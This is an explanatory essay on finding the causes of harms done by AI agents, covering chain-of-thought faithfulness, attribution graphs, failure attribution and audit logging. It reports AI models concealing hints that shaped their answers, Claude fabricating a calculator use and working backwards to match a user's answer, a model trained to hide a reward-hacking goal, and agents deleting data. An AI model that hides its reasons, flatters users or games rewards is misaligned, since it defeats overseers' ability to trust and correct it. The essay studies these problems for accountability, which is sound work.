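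Chen and colleagues tested for such omissions in 2025 by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint, then answered again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the case as influenced and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases with an acknowledgment.

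Young reports that Chen and colleagues found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own rates were higher, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an overall rate of 69.7% across 10,276 influenced cases. Bigger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference. There is no single rate at which a model's reasoning is faithful, so anyone quoting one should say which hints and judge were used.

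The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For comparison, he also ran a method that first searched for telltale words and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | What the model read | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword-first method |
|---|---|---|---|
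| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags beside the question give this option as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone got this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

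The difference is clearest with the professor hint. In at least 43% of the cases where that hint changed the answer, the reasoning passed the keyword-first test but failed Sonnet's. In most of these cases, the reasoning probably mentioned the professor but justified the answer on other grounds. The same could easily happen in an agent's trace. The reasoning might mention the note about the project group in passing, then justify the contractors' list on the grounds that contractors usually need budgets. Searching the trace would find the note, but would not show that it led to the agent's choice.

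Young's figures may be too low for a different reason. He ran each question without a hint only once, so some answers may have changed by chance, and a model isn't being unfaithful when it doesn't mention a hint that had no effect. One of his conditions gives a rough estimate of how many answers changed this way. Instead of adding text, he moved the target option to position A, and 186 of 5,976 answers changed to it. Consistency hints changed 650 answers, also out of 5,976. If about 186 of those changes were also due to chance, the true rate of acknowledgment for consistency hints would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. This correction is crude, since moving the options may itself affect answers, but an experiment on faithfulness ought to include repeated runs without hints.

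Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out nearly everything, so Young reads too much into the gap when he takes it to suggest that models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it. Still, an operator who saves only the agent's replies may lose most of the evidence that the model wrote down.

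#### Is an omission unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right, within limits. Every explanation is incomplete, and a model that doesn't mention the professor may still have written down steps it really used. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that imperfect reasoning can still be very informative for monitoring. If an agent writes that it will now delete the database, a monitor can stop it without knowing why it chose to.

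Finding a cause is more demanding, because the omitted item may be the one that needs fixing. Suppose investigators initially think there's a 50% chance that a skill's instruction influenced the agent. Suppose also that the agent's reasoning would cite the instruction as an influence 70% of the time if it was one, and 5% of the time if it wasn't. If the reasoning cites the instruction, the probability that it had an influence rises to 93%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 24%. Replacing the 70% with the 25% rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an omission lowers the probability only to 44%. The 50% and the 5% are invented, but for any model that often omits its influences, a mention is much stronger evidence than an omission.

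Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the final answer changed. How much the reasoning mattered varied considerably from task to task. If deleting the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the reasoning was not necessary for that answer, however sensible it looked.

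#### Reasoning that nobody can read

Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some changes in model architecture.

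Training can also make a model's reasoning more useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. In all three models tested, reasoning that had become less useful to monitors improved after this stage. That is encouraging for monitoring, but less so for finding causes. The sentence "I will send this to the contractors" is highly informative about the next action, but it wouldn't help an investigator find out which note or skill had suggested the contractors.

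### Building an attribution graph

Interpretability researchers look for structure in the values the network computes, so they don't have to rely on what the model writes about itself. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, each of which traces part of the route from a prompt to a single output token.

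One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The written answer is the same either way. To find out, the researchers proceeded as follows:

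1. They trained a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each token. A single neuron in a language model usually does several unrelated jobs. The second network uses *features* instead, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of these correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million features.
2. They ran the prompt through both networks. Wherever the imitation differed from the original, they added an *error node* to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret an error node, but it shows how much of the calculation remains unexplained. They copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and held them fixed.
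3. They calculated how strongly each active feature pushed the others and the output. These are the edges of the graph.
4. They removed the nodes and edges that made little difference, labelled the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a compact formula for the third step, in a slightly different version of the method. The attribution from a source *s* to a target *t* is

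*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a* is how active the source is and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.2 (these numbers are invented). The simple multiplication works because the researchers have frozen the parts of the network that would otherwise make the effect depend on everything else.

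The Dallas graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, another from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model was therefore reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time, so an explanation that included only one of these would have been wrong.

#### Testing the graph

A graph describes the imitation network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing values inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

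This is the but-for test applied inside a model. As usual with that test, someone has to choose what to put in place of the supposed cause, and suppressing Texas is a different experiment from replacing it with California. Another difficulty is that in some other examples, the researchers had to change features far beyond their normal activity to get an interesting effect. They take this as a sign that their graphs capture only part of the mechanism.

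The researchers informally estimated that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the graph covers a small fraction of what the model did. If the method fails on the prompt behind the email a firm is investigating, the firm can't switch to an easier prompt.

### Checking the reasoning against the mechanism

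Attribution graphs can show whether a model's written reasoning matches the calculation it performed. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as it had said. When it had to find the cosine of 23423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

In a third example, the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and gotten 4. Claude had to find the same cosine and then multiply it by 5. The graph showed that it instead worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine so that the result would be 4. Anyone reading its reasoning would have seen the steps in the usual order, with the cosine found first and then multiplied by 5.

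The researchers confirmed this partly by changing the answer the user suggested. Claude's reasoning then ended at the new suggestion, while in the square-root problem it kept reaching the right answer whatever the user suggested. This check required no access to the weights. An operator could run much the same check on a suspicious note or skill, and would learn whether it influenced the result but not how.

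The graph couldn't show why Claude had attended to the user's answer, because the method takes attention patterns from the original model without tracing what caused them. This limitation matters for agents. If the contacts add-on returned two correctly labelled lists and the model used the wrong one, a large part of the question is why it attended to that list. A graph might only confirm that the contractors' addresses came from the contractors' list, which would already be clear.

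#### A model with a hidden goal

Their closest example to an investigation of misbehaviour is a model that Marks and colleagues deliberately trained to have a bad goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model fictional research about mistakes that reward models make, such as preferring poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training taught it to exploit some of these mistakes. It began to exploit others too, including the one about poems, which suggested that it had learned a general strategy of getting high scores from reward models. The training also penalised it for mentioning the mistakes, so it didn't disclose them when asked, and asking it for its reasons would have been almost useless.

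Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the fictional research. It was active in all 100 short test prompts formatted as a conversation between a person and an assistant, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text lacked that format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of adding the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. In another case, after answering a question about law schools, the model added advice about calling 911 in 42% of 50 samples and about voting in 56%. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

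This is strong causal evidence that certain internal features contributed to a particular bad habit, even though the model would not disclose it. But the researchers already knew that the model had a hidden goal and what that goal was, and they could reproduce the habit at will. After a real accident, investigators may not know whether there is a goal to find, and the behaviour may appear only once in 2,000 emails.

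In their chocolate example, the same model would recommend chocolate as an ingredient for soup. In the graph, most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe features that training had apparently linked to it directly, and the path from the hidden goal was weak. But suppressing the hidden-goal features changed the answer to "vegetables". Those features were necessary despite their small contribution, so ranking features by contribution would not have shown which ones to change.

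### What later work has added

Researchers have since extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model that handles both images and text, but human experts still have to work out the final circuit from the graph. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of written reasoning and looks for structural signs of how the model computed that step. If these signs prove reliable, software might flag doubtful steps without a person labelling features by hand.

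Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They think it is still unclear whether current methods are good enough for the serious failures that ordinary testing misses. The risks they list include false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding. A labelled diagram of a model's "thoughts" would look persuasive in a dispute, and few of the people involved could tell whether the labels were right.

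Explaining one particular accident is much harder than explaining a well-chosen prompt. An attribution graph covers one token, while an agent may make hundreds of tool calls with a context of more than 100,000 tokens. In the budget case, an investigator could reduce the work by starting at the token where the model wrote "contractors" instead of "staff". But if that token had a probability of 27%, even the best possible graph would only explain why the probability was 27% and not 2%, because the token was then sampled at random.

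The work also requires access to the model's weights, and somebody has to train the imitation network first. For a closed model, usually only the provider can do this, so the injured firm would be relying on an investigation by one of the companies it might want to blame.

### Causes that never enter the model

Even a perfect account of the model would leave out part of the agent, such as what its access token allows it to do. Suppose two firms run the same model with the same context, and at both it writes the same command to delete a storage volume. The server rejects the command at one firm, where the token covers only web domains, but deletes the volume at the other, where the token covers everything. Every value inside the model was the same at both firms up to that command, so studying those values could not reveal that the outcomes differed because of the token's permissions, which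 are set on the server.

Permissions can sometimes influence the model too, because Codex describes them in the context and the model may not attempt an action described there as restricted. Interpretability could in principle measure that influence, but it couldn't show whether the description was true or what the server would have done with the command.

Skills are harder to separate from the model, because a skill can act through text or through code. If its text included an instruction to use the most recent contact list, a graph might show that sentence raising the probability of "contractors". If its code wrote an unsafe file, as the skill in the web-server health check did, the model computed nothing about the file, so looking inside the model would not reveal the cause. If the code returned the contractors' addresses under the staff list's name, the graph would show the model sensibly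 using the staff list. On its own, the graph would seem to show that no part of the agent was at fault.

Chu (2026) makes a related argument about security in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. He divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, memory, tools and the wider ecosystem, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. His theorem is about detecting attacks, and many accidents cross several layers, so it doesn't directly settle what caused a harm. But the same reasoning applies to any harm whose cause leaves the model's inputs and outputs looking normal.

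Explaining the email reset in *Agents of Chaos* required looking at both the model and its setup. Studying the model, Kimi K2.5, might have shown why it offered such a drastic solution, but someone had to look at the setup to learn that it had no tool for deleting a single email.

### People misreport their reasons too

One objection is that when an employee emails the wrong group, people accept the employee's explanation without demanding a brain scan. But psychologists have long known that such explanations are unreliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

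Almost five decades ago, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour by consulting general theories about what usually influences a person. As evidence, they noted that observers who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same reasons as the participants. Giving an agent's trace to a second model tests the agent's explanation in the same way, and Nisbett and Wilson's result suggests that people's explanations often fail this test too.

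In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people who demand that algorithms reveal their inner workings are often applying a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too. They would ask machines for the kind of explanation we accept from people, in terms of reasons and goals. This is a sensible limit on what a regulator should require. A bank can justify a credit limit by citing a customer's income and missed payments without describing what happened in an employee's brain, and a complete list of a model's calculations wouldn't help the customer either.

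The comparison is weaker when the purpose is to find a cause. An employee's stated reason is also unreliable evidence, but other people have long experience of how human explanations go wrong, and they usually know what the employee could see and do. Neither is true of an agent whose context came from four suppliers. Training can also shape a model's self-reports directly, as it did when Marks and colleagues penalised their model for mentioning its goal. People learn to hide their motives too, but a developer can change a model's answers by adjusting its weights and then deploy that model in thousands of firms, which no employer can do with an employee.

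Shapira and colleagues compare Ash's confidence in its own judgment with "objectivity bias", people's tendency to think themselves more objective than average. The comparison reasonably describes how Ash's messages read, but it doesn't show that a similar process produced them. The researchers caution that they use mental language for convenience and make no claim about what an agent experiences.

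In one way, a model is easier to test than the shoppers were. If somebody kept the text it was given, an investigator can rerun the model on that text as often as they like, or remove one sentence and run it again. The shoppers couldn't choose their stockings again with no memory of the first time, and nobody could suppress the part of their brains that preferred the right-hand side.

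## Can the faulty step be found in the agent's records?

One way to investigate a harm is to read the agent's trace and look for the step that went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of failed runs for testing whether language models can do it. The best method they tested named the right step about one time in seven. By late 2026, the best method was right about half the time on the same runs.

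### The Who&When test

Who&When contains 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on a task together. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs come from systems that a program put together, one log per system. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand.

Human experts read each log and agreed on its *decisive error*, the earliest mistake that passes a but-for test. A mistake passes if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the steps before it unchanged and the steps after it adjusted to the correction. The agent that made the decisive error is the responsible agent.

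Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting a language model to find the error:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and judges after each step whether the decisive error has happened yet. It stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model picks the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, and so on. A log of 100 steps takes about seven choices.

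A model that reads the whole log can lose track of details when the log is long. If it instead stops at the first apparent error, it can't check whether a later step corrected that error. In binary search, a wrong choice is final, so if each of seven choices is right 90% of the time, the model finds the faulty step only 48% of the time.

The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the faulty step. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times in a log, so a method can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. With three agents, a random guess would name the right one a third of the time. If a firm has only one agent and it sends out the salary budget, the firm already knows which agent was responsible.

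### Better scores since 2025

*AgenTracer* (2025) describes a fairly small model, trained for this task, that beat much larger general models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18% on Who&When. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for identifying the faulty step. Its method first identifies which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and chooses among the listed steps.

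In one Who&When log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*. The wrong answer appeared only at step 19, when the system gave the number of films the rankings had in common as five instead of six. DeFA connected the three steps, found that the table was correct and included the missing film, and correctly identified step 16 as the faulty step.

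The table shows the share of correct answers when every method used the same recent model, GLM-5.2.

| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Who&When Pro, agent | Who&When Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

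Newer models explain part of the improvement, since binary search found 37.5% of the faulty steps with another recent model, Qwen3.8-Max. They hardly helped the whole-log method, which stayed below 18% with all three models tested. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* reports an agent score of about 77%, higher than DeFA's, but its method found only 29% of the faulty steps in the Magentic-One logs and 52% in the others. The DeFA experiments did not include that method, so the scores may come from different settings.

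The last two columns come from *Who&When Pro*, a newer collection of 12,326 failed runs (the table uses text runs only, 300 for steps and 89 for agents). Its makers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the cases where the error turned success into failure, so each label is based on an experiment instead of an expert's opinion.

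Reading the whole log at once found 18% of the errors in Who&When but 70% of the inserted ones. Inserted errors may be easier to notice, or the experts' labels in Who&When may be less reliable. I suspect both matter. Either way, the 80% figure is a poor guide to real accidents.

The experimental labels can also be wrong by chance, because an agent often succeeds on some runs and fails on others, even with the same task and settings. Suppose that half of the inserted errors are harmless, that the harmful ones always cause failure, and that 20% of runs with a harmless error fail for some other reason. One in six of the failed runs would then have the wrong label. Continuing each run several times, with and without the error, would show how often the labels are wrong.

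Naming the kind of error is harder than finding the step. DeFA chose the right category, such as a hallucination or a badly formed tool call, in at most 41% of the Who&When Pro runs. Even a correct step and category may not identify the faulty part of the agent. For the budget email, "the model chose the contractors' list" could be the right answer even though an instruction in a skill led the model to choose it.

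### Why people and models disagree about the step

Errors can spread from one agent to the next. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. An agent that repeats such a mistake also looks wrong, even though it used its source faithfully.

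Their method therefore examines the handoffs between steps and judges whether each step introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. On 1,228 failed runs, it found the faulty step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the whole log at once. Using only the dependencies between steps gave mixed results. Judging how each step had used its source added another 2.4 to 3.4 points, a modest gain.

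Several corrections might also have prevented the same failure. Suppose the office agent looked up the wrong group and then failed to notice that all forty addresses were outside the firm. Correcting either mistake would have kept the budget private. Under the Who&When rule, the lookup is the decisive error because it came first, but the firm may find it easier to add a check before sending. As in the PocketOS case, the but-for test doesn't single out one of two necessary causes, and picking the earliest is only a convention.

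For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had caused the failure in 289 logs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper keeps all the answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them.

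They also found that language models, when asked several times, gave many of the same answers as the experts. They conclude that models did badly on Who&When because of the benchmark's design, not a lack of ability. This goes too far, because DeFA raised the score considerably using the same single-answer labels, so the earlier methods must have been part of the problem. A model that may give several answers also has more chances to match one of the experts.

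Experts agree more when the runs are short. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement among three annotators using Fleiss' kappa (unrelated to the κ of Hu and colleagues), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance. The score was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120. *Verifying the Verifiers* found very high agreement, 0.929, on a set of software tasks, but its annotators sorted failures into categories rather than identifying the faulty step.

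### Reading the log or rerunning the agent

All the methods in the table above only read logs. Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, so the model has to predict the corrected run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run by reading a finished log. They want investigators to make the correction and run the agent again.

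Some methods test a suspected step by rerunning the agent from that point. *DoVer* (2025) forms a hypothesis from the log, edits the suspected message or plan, and resumes the run from a saved checkpoint to see whether the result improves. It needs checkpoints, and adding them to existing systems took considerable engineering work. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) makes the model choose the suspected step again, continues the run, and compares how often each outcome occurs. It can also estimate Shapley values for steps that interact. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it has so far been validated only on two artificial examples with known causes.

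A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the next actions. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

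The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, so every copy got the same sequence of tool failures, which differed from the sequence in the original run. Once the snapshots included the position, all 24 states matched. An investigator who had only compared the copies with each other would have trusted them. The mismatch never changed the final result in this experiment because the script retried the failed calls. Nobody has yet measured how much such mismatches affect a real model's decisions.

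Investigators also have to decide what to change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four options:

- repair an error in the history;
- attribute the same text to a different source;
- replace the history with neutral text of the same length;
- insert an error that wasn't there.

The apparent source of a text can strongly affect whether a model corrects errors in it. Chen and colleagues moved identical wrong claims between the model's own thoughts and messages from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claim changed by between 23 and 93 percentage points.

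The investigator also has to restore the agent's surroundings. If an agent has deleted a database, an investigator who corrects the conversation but leaves the database missing is testing a situation that never existed. For the budget email, the firm would need the June contact lists and a fake mail server, so that the rerun doesn't send the budget to the contractors again. An exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case the firm would have to compare many runs with and without the change.

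### Why a warning sign may not be a cause

Hu and colleagues trained monitors to estimate the risk of failure while an agent was still working. They used traces from four benchmarks, including WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. They labelled a partial run dangerous if it ended in failure within a few more steps. The monitors recognised such runs much better than random scoring or a general language model.

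One type of monitor sorts partial runs into a few states that a person can interpret. The state "misaligned search query", in which the agent typically types "CMU", has a risk of 0.510, based on 643 partial runs, compared with 0.038 for "task-specific search". Hu and colleagues attribute the misaligned query to the skill's developer, who in their view failed to specify the limits of the search. They attribute another risky state, in which the agent leaves for Google, to the platform's operator.

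These attributions don't follow from the risks, because nobody changed the skill, corrected the query or compared the results. The published description of the state doesn't identify a skill either. Hu and colleagues' own measure, κ, also requires the probability of harm without the developer's decisions, which the monitors don't estimate.

A hard task could cause both the bad query and the failure. Suppose half of all tasks are hard. Agents make a misaligned query in 60% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones, and they fail 80% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones whether or not they make the query. Runs with the query would then fail about 75% of the time and runs without it about 31% of the time. The query would be a good warning sign, but preventing it would not reduce the number of failures.

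Something similar may be happening in the customer-service example, where a risky state covers cases in which the agent refuses or transfers an unusual request, such as adding insurance after a booking. The company's policy may require the refusal, and these conversations may go badly because the request is unusual.

Counts can also mislead simply because some attack routes are tested more often than others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at a collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones arrived in responses from online services. But 84.6% of the labelled test cases used such responses, so the figure doesn't show that this route is especially dangerous.

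A monitor that doesn't identify causes can still be useful, because an operator could use it to pause an agent in a risky state and ask a person to look. To find out whether the query matters, researchers would have to restore runs from just before it, substitute a better query in some of them, and compare the failure rates. They would need another comparison, with the skill's instructions changed, before blaming the skill's developer.

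### What a useful record contains

Part of the difficulty is that logs can omit what the agent saw. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a newer benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the context the agent saw at every step, whereas Who&When includes only each step's output. In Yue's case, a log of outputs would have been badly misleading because it would have shown her instruction and then the deletions, but not the summary from which the instruction had disappeared.

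*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things a record should show: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. In one example, an agent emails confidential information to an outsider. The log shows a database query and an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person had approved the second attempt. Without those entries, nobody can tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

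They also prove that if deciding whether an agent broke a rule requires information that none of the relevant entries contains, the question is undecidable from the log, however long it is. For example, if a firm requires approval for every attachment that leaves the company but its log format has no field for approvals, the log can't show whether the agent complied.

For the budget email, a useful record would contain at least the following.

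| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The context at each step, with the source of each part | Whether the model had the right list, and whether an instruction came from the employee, a skill or memory |
| Versions of the model, framework and skills, and the sampling settings | Whether an update had changed something, and what to install for a rerun |
| The permissions in force at the time | Whether the agent could email outsiders without approval |
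| Tool calls with all their arguments and results | Whether the contacts add-on returned the wrong addresses |
| Approvals, retries and blocked attempts | Whether a person or a rule had a chance to stop the email |
| Changes to memory and settings | Who recorded what "the project group" meant, and when |

The operator can't fill in all of this alone. In August 2025, faults on Anthropic's servers changed its model's answers while the model's name stayed the same, so the provider would have to record the version of the serving software too. A log also can't replace the documentation and access that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* calls for. It may show that the agent used the contacts add-on but not what the add-on was supposed to do.

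### Tampering, cost and privacy

The party that keeps the log may also have to pay for the harm. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection against tampering. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can check.

A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, which changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, the code for entry *i* also depends on the code before it:

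*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *e*ᵢ is the entry and *H* is the hash function. Altering the tenth entry changes its code and every later one, so a checker would notice. But a firm that controls the whole log could alter the entry and recompute the rest of the chain. If it also holds the signing key, it could sign the new version. Sending the latest code to an outside party every hour would prevent this, because the rewritten chain would no longer match the outsider's copy.

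None of these measures ensures that an entry is true. Li, Li and Li (2026) warn in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that attacker-controlled content can distort an agent's logs. If a skill returns the contractors' list but logs it as the staff list, a signature only preserves the false entry. It's safer for the framework itself to record the addresses it received.

Checking and recording each tool call takes little time. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that examines calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or less than two seconds for a turn with 200 calls. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records are more reliable for identifying the component that made a call than for tracing the chain of people and agents that led to it.

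Storage is manageable if the framework doesn't save the same text repeatedly. A context of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes of English text. Saving a full copy for each of 200 calls would take about 80 megabytes, but each context mostly repeats the one before it. Saving only the new text in each call, plus a full copy whenever the framework compacts the conversation, would usually take a few megabytes at most.

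Privacy is a harder problem. A complete record of the budget email contains the salary budget, and other traces might contain medical appointments or passwords. The log becomes another confidential file that someone could leak. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how an operator collects, keeps and redacts evidence. A firm could restrict access, delete old traces, or store a hash of an attachment instead of the attachment itself. The hash would confirm which file the agent sent if the firm still had the file, but it couldn't restore a lost one. Restricting access also makes faults harder to investigate, as it did when Anthropic's engineers were looking for the server faults.

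When the logs are gone, investigators can sometimes recover some information from the output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote which passage. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in groups of four to six agents, but only 22% to 24% in a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed. Someone has to install it before the incident, and it can't recover tool calls or permissions.

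### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor how the system works in use. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. Six months would have been long enough to preserve both the March note about the project group and the June email.

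The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

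An office agent that sends budgets would probably not count as high-risk, so the firm in the example might not have to keep a log under these rules. The Act also specifies little about what a log must contain. It sets minimum contents for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who checked the result, but not for other high-risk systems. A provider might comply without saving the context given to its model, which is often what an investigator needs most.

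### Tracing an agent to its owner

An injured outsider may not even know whose records to ask for, as the matplotlib maintainer found. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find an agent's operator in *Who Owns This Agent?*. It relies on the fact that most capable agents send what they read to a model on a provider's servers, and the provider records each request under a customer's account:

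1. An authorised party, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it.
2. It notes when the agent read the signal.
3. It sends the signal and a narrow time window to the model providers.
4. Each provider searches its own logs and identifies any matching session and account.

The simplest signal is a unique code, such as a made-up reference number in a support message. Providers can find it with an ordinary text search, and in the tests they would have found every code that reached the model. Some web agents remove parts of a page before the model reads it, so the code works best in visible text.

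An operator who wants to hide can remove or reword anything that looks like a code, so for this case the researchers use combinations of broader properties, such as a caller's mood and topic or a web page's purpose and layout. The authority secretly picks *k* properties from a longer list and works them into what the agent reads. A session matches if the provider's software detects at least *m* of them. The table gives results for *k* = 5.

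| Setting | Required matches (*m*) | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible properties and changes each one it finds. This defeats the method in most conversations at this setting. With nine properties, the method still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers, so a scammer's agent would have trouble working with the text.

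Even a false-match rate of 1.5% is a serious limitation, because if 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, it would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter threshold of six matches out of nine would reduce this to about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore expect the provider to review a ranked list of candidates before anyone acts on it. Their study also used synthetic conversations and did not include a trial on any provider's real logs. In the other two settings, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

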